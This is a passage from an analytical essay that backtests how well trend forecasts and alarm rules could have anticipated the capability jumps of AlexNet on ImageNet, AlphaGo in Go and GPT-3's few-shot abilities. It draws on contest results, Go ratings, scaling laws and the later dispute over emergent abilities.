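where n is the number of scores. A line has two adjustable quantities, its height and its slope, so it passes exactly through any two points. With n = 2 the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. The perfect fit is no evidence that the trend is steady, and there is no margin of error to put around 23.4%.

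Suppose yearly deviations are independent, with an assumed standard deviation of s. The forecast is twice the second score minus the first, so its error compared with the third score has a standard deviation of s × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 s. If s were one point, a miss of 7.0 points would be nearly three standard deviations, a clear surprise. If s were four points, the same miss would be well under one standard deviation and no surprise. The first two scores are equally compatible with both values of s.

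The best score each year depends much more on which teams enter and what they have invented than on chance in the selection of test images, which moves a score by only about 0.1 points with 100,000 images. Without NEC-UIUC, the best error of 2010 would have been 33.6%, and the straight line would have predicted 18.0% for 2012. Against that trend, AlexNet was only 0.2 years ahead. Without XRCE in 2011, the best error would have risen to 31.0% and the forecast would have been 33.8%. Leaving out a single team can thus produce a forecast as low as 18% or as high as 34%, which seems to me a good reason to distrust any threshold now proposed for this series. AI Impacts likewise calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

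### What else was visible

The PASCAL VOC contest, a forerunner of the ImageNet contest, had run since 2005, and its longer series could have given some idea of how irregular yearly progress in vision was. But its 2010 edition had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images, and a threshold taken from it would assume that ImageNet scores were equally irregular. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper that deep neural networks needed far more labelled data and computation than researchers had previously given them. A contest with so few images would also tend to hide their advantage.

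Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues won several smaller contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors. These networks look for the same visual patterns in every part of an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare part of their design with that group's, and credit the group with an error below 0.3% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is close to human performance. These results appeared before September 2012 and came from the same general method as AlexNet. Still, recognising a digit is much easier than choosing among 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

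There were gains in speech recognition too. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) cites several studies in which deep networks had beaten the standard acoustic models, some on realistic tasks with large vocabularies. The paper introduced dropout, a training method that switches off a random half of the network's units on each training example, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. On TIMIT, a benchmark of clean recorded speech, dropout reduced the network's error from 22.7% to 19.7%, a record for methods that use no information about who is speaking. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the researchers reached an error of 15.6%, compared with a previous best of 18.5% among published results without extra transformed images.

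The same paper, published on 3 July 2012, contains by far the most relevant evidence, in a paragraph reporting a test on the 2010 ImageNet images. With a single guess per image, a convolutional network trained with dropout had an error rate of 42.4%. The previous record was 45.7%, and the 2010 contest winner's error rate was about 47%. So two months before the forecast date, the group that went on to win the 2012 contest had already published a record on the 2010 contest's data, using an earlier network similar to the winning one.

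It was hard to tell from the July result how well the network would do with five guesses. If top-5 error fell in proportion to single-guess error, 42.4% would correspond to about 23.8%, roughly what the old trend predicted. Extending a line through the two earlier record-holders, for which both errors were known, gives about 20% instead. The July result was therefore a good reason to think that a neural network might win, but a much weaker reason to expect it to win by ten points.

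### Adequate warning or hindsight

The case for adequate warning is that these successes had a common explanation. Networks that learn their own visual features improve with more data and computation, whereas hand-designed features improve only as fast as people can design better ones. ImageNet had recently supplied the data, and graphics processors had made the computation affordable. On this view, researchers missed the signs because they were prejudiced. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so supposedly offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' own account, written five years after they won, but a rejection on those grounds suggests that some reviewers were discounting evidence they should have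 weighed.

However, an observer in 2012 would have had to pick these signs out from many others, some of which pointed to other outcomes. The ImageNet data had been available for two contests, and no neural network had come close to winning either. One team used a neural network in 2010 to compress hand-designed features, and its entry finished last in ImageNet's results for that year. Graphics processors were not a reliable sign either, because the University of Amsterdam had used one in 2011 to train a conventional classifier and won the object-locating part of the contest.

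Fisher vectors made little further progress in the autumn 2012 ImageNet contest, although they had looked like a method on the rise. A Fisher vector summarises thousands of hand-designed measurements of small image patches in one long list of numbers. Using this method, XRCE had cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8% in a single year, though on partly different categories. That looks more impressive than anything neural networks had achieved on ImageNet by August 2012.

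Even an observer who trusted the neural-network results would probably have underestimated AlexNet. If the ImageNet error had fallen by the same proportion as the CIFAR-10 error, the winner's error rate would have been about 21.8%.

I think the hindsight view is stronger for the contests on digits and other small images, and for speech. Those results became decisive evidence only once AlexNet had shown that the method carried over to large, varied photographs, which people had doubted. The July paper, however, concerned the same images and beat the best published method, so its relevance was clear before the outcome was known. An attentive specialist who read it should have raised the probability of a neural-network victory. AlexNet's hardware would have alerted few outsiders, since training took two graphics cards five to six days, though its place in the longer record of training compute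 is a separate matter.

### When an alarm could have sounded

The series of winning scores gave no forewarning. Its forecast was far too high, it offered no basis for a threshold, and any rule that compares the winner with the trend can only raise an alarm once there is a winner. A different rule, "alarm when a previously uncompetitive method sets a record on the contest's data", would have worked. It would have fired on 3 July, 101 days before the Toronto team presented its result at the 12 October workshop. But there is no sign that anyone was using this rule at the time, and its rate of false alarms is unknown. It is also debatable whether the alarm would have come before the jump. The jump was arguably already partly public, because on the 2010 images the July network had achieved 3.3 of the 8.2 points by which AlexNet finally lowered the single-guess record.

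Detection was almost immediate. ImageNet sent preliminary results to the participants on 8 October and published the full results on 13 October, the day after the workshop. AlexNet beat the second team by 9.8 points, compared with winning margins of 5.4 and 5.2 in the two earlier contests, so the result stood out even without a threshold for the trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives a median error of 19% for five people without special training, and AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that. Comparing entries with this human baseline would have given the same detection date, but nobody could have done so in 2012 because the baseline dates from 2020.

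The 2013 results were the first to show that progress had also become faster. If it had returned to its old pace after the 2012 jump, the 2013 winner would have had an error rate of 14% or 15%. The actual rate was 11.7%, and most entries were now deep convolutional networks. In relative terms, the winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011 and 36% in 2012, then by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. It reached 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), below the roughly 5% of a trained human. The lead time was therefore about zero for the jump in level and about minus one year for the jump in slope.

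## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2016: Go ratings and the scale of the effort

On 27 January 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind had played the match on 5–9 October 2015 and kept the result secret for 110 days. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Computer Go is a better subject for a backtest than ImageNet because Go programs had several years of ratings and people had published forecasts based on them.

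### Ranks, stones and Elo

A Go beginner starts at about 30 kyu, improves to 1 kyu and then climbs through the dan grades (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). One amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free extra move for the weaker player. Professionals have a separate dan scale with smaller steps. The website computer-go.info, which tracks matches between humans and programs, puts a professional 1 dan at amateur 6⅓ dan and a professional 9 dan at amateur 9 dan (*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*). It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ grades. Its conversion puts Fan Hui (professional 2 dan) at about amateur 6⅔ dan and Lee Sedol (professional 9 dan) at amateur 9 dan.

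Handicap stones also convert into Elo ratings. In DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) equate one amateur dan with a gap of about 230 Elo points, which means the stronger player wins 79% of games.

The best running record of program strength comes from KGS, an internet server where programs earned ranks by playing ordinary human users. The program Zen set each of these marks:

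| Date | Zen's rank on KGS |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan |
| August 2010 | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | 6 dan |
| 28 January 2016 | 7 dan |

The ranks from 5 dan upwards come from a Go forum. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma (2011) warned there that Zen had earned its rank in fast games and that programs were typically about one stone weaker in slower games. That is probably why the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives Zen only 4 dan for 2011 and 5 dan for 2012.

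*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In an annual challenge against young Taiwanese players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but didn't fall at all during another three-year period.

### The forecasts as they stood

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match, reports that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. The KGS record is consistent with his prediction, since Zen was at 5 dan in June 2011 and at one dan a year would have reached 9 dan in 2015.

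Three years later, Rémi Coulom was much more pessimistic. His program Crazy Stone had just beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, The Escapist reported, citing *Wired*. Yoda was a 9 dan, so the win put Crazy Stone at about 5½ dan, in line with the KGS ranks. Coulom told *Wired* that it might take ten years for a program to win without a handicap. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also gave about a decade, assuming programs improved by one dan a year. At that pace, Zen would go from 5 dan to 9 dan in four years, so Bostrom must have placed the world champion about ten grades above the programs. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much stronger programs had to become.

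The third forecast came from Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker. Brundage asked him at a conference in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage published this conversation only after DeepMind's announcement, so it can't count as a public warning.

By then the KGS trend had slowed. The table adds three straight-line forecasts from Zen's ranks, with 9 dan as the level of the top professionals.

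| Forecast | Made in | Date for top-level play |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Line through August 2010 and March 2012 | March 2012 | October 2013 |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 |
| Bowling | early 2015 | 2020 at the latest |
| Line through August 2010 and January 2015 | January 2015 | June 2019 |
| Line through the last three years | January 2015 | January 2024 |

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. Grace's 2020 article dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Yamashita's forecast was therefore one or two years early, depending on which date is used, and was closer than any forecast in the table that used later data. Zen gained three dan in 19 months and then none for almost four years, so updating Yamashita's forecast with later data would have made it less accurate. Brundage accepts that the slowdown would have pushed the forecast back,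 but doubts that anyone extrapolating would have predicted ten years or more. A line fitted to the whole period supports him, but one fitted to the three-year window gives a result close to Coulom's estimate. Allowing one more stone for slow games moves the two forecasts from January 2015 to late 2020 and 2027.

Forum polls show that the slowdown surprised people who followed the record closely. In June 2011, half of the 30 voters in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* expected a program to reach 6 dan in six months to a year, and Zen did so in nine months. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), 22 of 27 voters expected a program to reach 7 dan within two years. It took three years and ten months, and nobody had chosen the option for three to five years.

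### Neural networks before the announcement

The programs of 2012 chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. They played out thousands of partly random games from the current position, simulating more games from the moves that led to more wins. AlphaGo kept this search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes plausible moves, so the search can skip most of the roughly 250 legal ones. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search needn't play every line to the end. DeepMind trained the first policy network to predict human moves in 30 million KGS positions, improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained the value network on the results of such games.

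Other researchers had published the first of these steps more than a year before the announcement. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a network on professional games. Without any search, it beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The wiki also lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that month about neural networks looking set to "thrash" the best human players. A few days later, members of the computer-Go mailing list were discussing Chris Maddison and colleagues' *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). Maddison later helped build AlphaGo.

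These results were encouraging, but the networks did not yet play strongly. A later estimate put Clark and Storkey's network at 4 or 5 kyu, nine or ten grades below Zen. Silver and colleagues report that the best earlier networks trained only on human moves had won 11% of games against Pachi, a 2 dan program. Their own policy network, after training by self-play, won 85% without any search. No outsider knew of that improvement before January 2016.

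Those papers were the main technical evidence available before the Fan Hui match, and more arrived between the match and its announcement. Late in 2015, researchers at Facebook described a program called darkforest, which played at a stable 3 dan without search. The version with search, darkfmcts3, reached 5 dan, two or three grades better than a few months before. It came third in a KGS tournament on 10 January 2016. According to the hardware list for that event, the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, four of the eight entries used graphics processors (GPUs) or neural networks, so the method was spreading quickly. Yet MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine*, published after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, still described the best humans as beating the best programs "with ease".

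A new version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, one day after DeepMind's announcement and so too late to serve as a warning. Some forum members doubted the rank at first because the program had mostly played handicap games against weaker players, but within days it had beaten several opponents of 7 and 8 dan.

### The size of the jump in stones

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, which is too lopsided to measure the gap well, so the handicap games are more useful. Running on one machine, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap, worth about 3½ stones, and won 77% of games. A 77% win rate corresponds to 210 Elo points, or 0.9 stones, so AlphaGo was about 4.4 stones stronger. The version running on many machines also beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, which raises the lead to 5.3 stones. If the Crazy Stone in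 these tests was about 5 dan, as yoyoma guessed, the many-machine version was about 10.3 dan, or 4.3 stones above Zen's record.

The games against Fan Hui suggest a much smaller lead. He lost all five formal games but won two of the five faster, informal ones. AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games put it about one dan above him, at 7.7 dan, which is 1.7 stones above Zen's record. Ten games is a small sample, but games between programs can also exaggerate a difference that matters less against people. The calculation below converts both estimates into years of progress.

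| Earlier trend | If AlphaGo gained 1.7 stones | If it gained 4.3 stones |
|---|---|---|
| One dan a year, continued from March 2012 | 1.9 years behind | 0.7 years ahead |
| Average pace from August 2010 to October 2015 (0.58 dan a year) | 2.9 years ahead | 7.4 years ahead |
| Pace of the last three years (none) | no finite answer | no finite answer |

AlphaGo was thus either roughly on schedule or many years early, depending mostly on whether the slow years count as a new trend or as a temporary delay. A backtester can't settle this with more precise ratings.

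AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) doesn't provide an independent estimate for Go, which isn't among its finished cases. In its project list, as quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts called recent Go programs a particularly important possible discontinuity to check, with an adjustment for hardware. It did finish a case on chess, where it found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

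### Brundage's adjustment for hardware, data and team size

Brundage argues that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes two different states of the art, one for small teams with a few processors and one for a large company with a cluster. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which let him estimate how much of the gap came from computing power during play. (The computation used for training is a separate quantity.)

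| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest AlphaGo tested | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, in the games against programs | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 |
| Largest AlphaGo tested | 1,920 | 280 |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| abakus, in the January 2016 tournament | 128 cores | 8 |

With two seconds per move, the smallest version of AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2200 and the largest was well over 3000. More hardware alone raised the same algorithm by at least 800 points, or 3½ dan, from amateur to professional strength. According to Brundage, the smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen.

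Someone who knew the earlier studies would not have found this gain very surprising. Grace's 2013 report gives a gain of about 100 Elo points for each doubling of computation, diminishing with further doublings. Going from 1 GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, which would add about 800 points at 100 points each. But Grace also notes that programs gained less when researchers spread them over clusters without fast shared memory, so nobody could have been sure that a program would keep improving on a cluster of that size.

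The last two rows of the table show a weakness in the hardware argument. Brundage knew of no rival with more than about 36 CPUs, and of only one, darkfmcts3, that definitely used GPUs. But abakus had 128 processor cores and as many GPUs as single-machine AlphaGo, and it didn't win its tournament. Darkfmcts3 had eight times as many GPUs as either and played at 5 dan. The machines differ too much for an exact comparison, as Brundage says. Still, if hardware explained nearly all of AlphaGo's lead, these programs should have come closer to it, so DeepMind's algorithms must have contributed a good deal.

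One of Brundage's two further adjustments is for data. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games that DeepMind had gathered from the KGS Go server, so some of its strength might have come from better data. He noted that nobody could tell how much until someone trained a program entirely by self-play. In October 2017, DeepMind presented a version trained that way, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Human games were therefore not essential in the long run, though they may have been in 2015.

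The other adjustment is for the number of people who worked on each program. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Grace found in 2013 that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, and that Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi each came from only one or two people. Facebook's program also had one or two. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it isn't obvious whether it departed from a trend properly adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

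He also used the hardware results to forecast the match against Lee. AlphaGo would have about five minutes per move instead of two seconds, so he extended the relation between GPUs and Elo to the equivalent amount of computation. This gave a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level. Given that rating and the improvements DeepMind was known to be making, he thought AlphaGo had "a very good chance". The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put its probability of winning at 65% and 64%.

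AlphaGo's 4–1 win supports the conclusion of Brundage's projection more than its method. An evenly matched player would win at least four of five games 19% of the time, so the result is consistent with a rating of 3500, but also with a much higher one. DeepMind had also changed the program since October. Still, the projection showed before the match that AlphaGo could catch up with the top professionals without any new idea, even though the gap made it look like an amateur beside them.

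### Whether a concentration of effort belongs inside the trend

On the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he attributed this claim to DeepMind's paper. Silver and colleagues actually wrote that people had previously believed the feat to be at least a decade away, which is a claim about expert opinion, not the trend. Coulom's view fits that description, but Yamashita's extrapolation and Bowling's answer do not. Measured by ratings, AlphaGo was ten years ahead only if one gives great weight to the years without progress.

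Yudkowsky has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the ten-year figure. In a later passage, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo involved very little innovation over earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He argues that one can find gradual technical precursors, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. Brundage could accept nearly all of this, since he also thinks that familiar methods took Go programs a long way once DeepMind had combined them and scaled them up.

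Yudkowsky and Brundage disagree about what the trend should include, and both positions are reasonable. Yudkowsky looks at playing strength over time, which is what the world will experience, so a company suddenly spending far more on the problem can break the trend. Brundage wants to plot playing strength against hardware, data and effort to see whether the methods have improved faster than usual. On his plot, a sudden increase in spending moves a program along the curve, and only an unusually good result for that spending counts as a break.

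Brundage's adjusted trend helps with early warning only if outsiders can see the scale of the effort in advance. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. This was a good conditional forecast, but DeepMind revealed the size of its team and cluster only when it announced the result, so nobody outside could tell that the condition had been met. Outsiders in 2015 therefore had only the unadjusted trend, although the adjusted one makes AlphaGo less surprising in retrospect.

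### What would have raised an alarm

Zen's KGS rank gave no warning. It had been flat since March 2012, and a rule such as "alarm when a program gains a new dan grade" would have fired on 28 January 2016, a lead time of minus one day. An alarm based on whether progress was speeding up or slowing down would have been worse, because it would have reassured observers in 2015.

The rule that would have worked for AlexNet, "alarm when a previously uncompetitive method sets a record on the contest's data", gives an ambiguous result here. If predicting expert moves counts as the contest, the papers of December 2014 triggered the alarm 13 months before the announcement. If only playing strength counts, the alarm never came in time, because the published networks were far weaker than Zen. Anyone who chooses the first reading now does so with hindsight. The *MIT Technology Review* headline is better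 evidence because it was a warning published in December 2014, though it gave no date by which to judge it. In *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*, 伊藤 and 村松 (2016) called the papers of 2014 and 2015 an omen, but added that AlphaGo exceeded what researchers in the field had expected. The papers gave good reason to expect faster progress, but little reason to expect a victory over a professional within a year.

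Yudkowsky wrote that he had earlier named a neural network playing Go far above trend as a warning sign for AI in general. He had done so only in private conversation, so nobody can check the wording or what else he listed. AlphaGo itself triggered the warning sign, so the sign detected the jump in Go rather than predicting it.

Outsiders detected the jump as soon as DeepMind disclosed the result, but that was 110 days after the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo's five wins in that match and its handicap games against Crazy Stone looked exceptional even without a trend line for comparison, and forecasters soon gave it better than even odds against Lee Sedol. The announcement gave the public 42 days' notice of the Lee match, in which a program defeated a top professional for the first time.

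## GPT-3, 2020: predictable loss and unpredicted abilities

In late May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, but given a few worked examples, it could translate, answer questions or add numbers without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported how GPT-3 and seven smaller versions scored on dozens of tasks.

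At the start of May 2020, the month GPT-3 was published, a forecaster knew of two earlier models: GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced in February 2020 with 17 billion. The forecaster also had a published formula linking computation to performance, which forecasters of AlexNet and AlphaGo had lacked. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had presented it four months before GPT-3.

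### Next-word loss and its power law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over a large sample of unseen text, and a lower loss means better prediction. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among.

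Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell steadily as training compute rose:

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. The formula assumes that compute is divided as efficiently as possible between model size and data. Under this power law, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%.

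For 100 times more compute, the formula gives

100^(−0.050) = 0.794

or a loss about 21% lower. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted an exponent of 0.057 to less efficient training runs, which would make the fall 23%, but they recommended the first version for predictions.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute was roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The formula predicts a loss of 1.76 for that much compute, compared with 2.22 for a hundredth as much. This corresponds to a drop in perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, from 9.2 to 5.8.

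Brown and colleagues reported that the power law had continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure", so the forecast of a 21% fall in loss was about right. GPT-2's score on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of newspaper text, was public beforehand and allows a rougher check. Perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, which is a 16% fall in loss. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's training at tens of petaflop/s-days and GPT-3's at several thousand, so the formula would have predicted a fall of something like 21%. I would count this as a fairly good forecast too, given that the ratio of compute is approximate and that Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to web text.

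However, the forecast depended on the amount of compute, and outsiders didn't know how much OpenAI was using. They could at best extrapolate the growth in model size. The largest model size had grown about elevenfold between February 2019 and February 2020, and at that pace a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 did. GPT-3 also appears in the record of training compute, a separate indicator.

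Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the predicted loss would be lower than the available data allowed. They warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3's training compute of 3,650 petaflop/s-days falls within that range, so a careful reader in May 2020 couldn't have ruled out that the curve would flatten before reaching GPT-3's scale.

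### Scores by model size

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a forecaster interested in particular abilities needs task scores. Brown and colleagues tested each model in several ways. In a zero-shot test, the model gets at most a description of the task. In a few-shot test, it also gets solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Neither test changes the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, which trains the model further on thousands of examples of one task.

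The table gives percentage scores on three kinds of task, with the zero-shot score first in each cell and the few-shot score second. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, which a reader can work out only by following all of it. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tests of language understanding. Each addition test has 2,000 random sums, and only exactly correct answers count.

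| Parameters | LAMBADA | SuperGLUE | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 / 22.0 | 40.6 / 50.2 | 0.70 / 2.00 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| 350 million | 54.3 / 40.4 | 47.4 / 56.2 | 0.65 / 4.10 | 0.10 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| 760 million | 60.4 / 63.2 | 46.8 / 56.8 | 0.70 / 3.50 | 0.05 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 / 57.0 | 49.6 / 60.0 | 0.85 / 4.50 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
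| 2.7 billion | 67.1 / 78.1 | 50.1 / 64.3 | 1.10 / 8.90 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 / 79.1 | 52.3 / 63.6 | 2.54 / 11.9 | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 / 81.3 | 54.4 / 66.9 | 15.4 / 55.5 | 1.40 / 8.40 | 0.15 / 0.40 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 / 86.4 | 58.2 / 73.2 | 76.9 / 100.0 | 34.2 / 80.4 | 4.00 / 25.5 |

Performance on the language tasks improves with nearly every increase in model size. Addition hardly improves until the two largest models, and the largest, GPT-3, gets every two-digit sum right. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

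### What the smaller models would have predicted

The simplest way to predict the largest model's few-shot scores from those of the seven smaller models is to plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of parameters and extend a straight line. The next table shows the predictions from two such lines, one fitted to all seven smaller models and the other to only the two largest of those seven.

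| Few-shot task | Line through all seven | Line through the last two | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | over 100 | 90 | 86.4 |
| SuperGLUE | 76 | 80 | 73.2 |
| 2-digit addition | 54 | over 100 | 100.0 |
| 3-digit addition | 7.5 | 38 | 80.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 0.5 | 1.4 | 25.5 |

Straight-line extrapolations overestimate scores on the language tasks and greatly underestimate them on longer sums. SuperGLUE was the easiest to extrapolate, with errors of three and seven points. A curve with a ceiling would do better on LAMBADA, but choosing one for addition would be even harder, because six of the seven scores give almost no information about the curve's shape.

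Brown and colleagues also asked the models to restore words spelled backwards. At 13 billion parameters, the few-shot scores were 0.40% on four-digit addition and 0.42% on reversed words, and the smaller models also scored close to zero on both. At 175 billion parameters, the score on four-digit addition rose to 25.5%, while the score on reversed words was still only 0.44%. No rule based only on model size and the scores of models up to 13 billion parameters could have distinguished the two tasks in advance.

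Even this exercise overstates what an outsider could have predicted, because Brown and colleagues published the small models' scores together with GPT-3's. A developer who tested the 13-billion-parameter model first would have seen accuracy on two-digit addition rise from 12% to 56% and had good reason to expect further improvement. The public had only scores from other laboratories. On LAMBADA, the record was Turing-NLG's 68.0%, which was 1.5 points above the score of a model half its size. Adding 1.5 points for each further doubling gives a forecast of 73% for 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's zero-shot score was three points higher than that, and its few-shot score was 13 points higher.

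Most of the larger miss comes from the prompt format OpenAI used. In LAMBADA's usual format, nothing indicates that the next word must end the sentence, so a model assigns some probability to words that would continue it. OpenAI's few-shot version presents each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, from which a model can learn that exactly one word is missing. This format lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. With it, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. Part of the apparent slowdown on LAMBADA before May 2020 therefore came from the test format, and anyone using the published scores as an indicator would have underestimated what existing models could do.

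### Forecasts from before the release

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020), a paper on what language models can't learn from text alone, drew the opposite conclusion from the slow progress on LAMBADA. Based partly on that gain of 1.5 points, it argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", a passage Brown and colleagues quote. Its first version was published on 21 April 2020, five weeks before GPT-3. Because it put this view on record before the outcome was known, the paper is valuable evidence that specialists could read the benchmark data of the time as a sign that scaling was nearly exhausted.

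Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better, but their forecast was about loss. They said it would be important to find out whether lower loss led to better results on relevant tasks, and warned that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They also predicted that larger models would be more "sample-efficient", meaning that they would need fewer training examples to reach a given loss. This was not a forecast of few-shot learning, which happens after training has ended.

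In March 2019, an amateur forecaster guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The forecaster later reported having expected three abilities: translation, generating pictures from text, and generating text from pictures. The forecaster was right about the size and date, was wrong about pictures, and didn't mention learning from examples in the prompt.

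Accounts written after the release are weaker evidence, but they agree on what had been hard to foresee. The essay *scaling hypothesis* says that most people, including its author, were surprised that the returns to scale continued, although OpenAI had forecast this. It calls GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples even more surprising. *gpt 3 a disappointing paper* is much less impressed, and says that past experience would certainly have led people to expect better language modelling from a 175-billion-parameter model, and similar gains on other tasks with fine-tuning. Neither writer claims to have predicted the few-shot results.

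Nobody seems to have published a forecast before late May 2020 of how well a larger model would learn from examples in its prompt. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called it "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve strongly with scale, but that statement was published together with the results, not before them. GPT-2 had given limited reason to expect such an improvement. Without fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 4% of the questions on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. After GPT-3's release, *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated the results on 63 benchmarks to still larger models, but warned that having data from eight model sizes left a great deal of uncertainty.

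### The dispute over emergence

In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, named the pattern seen on addition problems. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On few-shot tasks, this means that performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). The paper concludes that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

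If that is right, an alarm rule based on the task's own score can't warn of an ability before it appears. The earliest possible alarm comes when the score rises above chance, and by then at least one model already has some of the ability. There may still be useful notice before a stronger version arrives, as there was between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models on two-digit addition, but there was practically none on four-digit addition.

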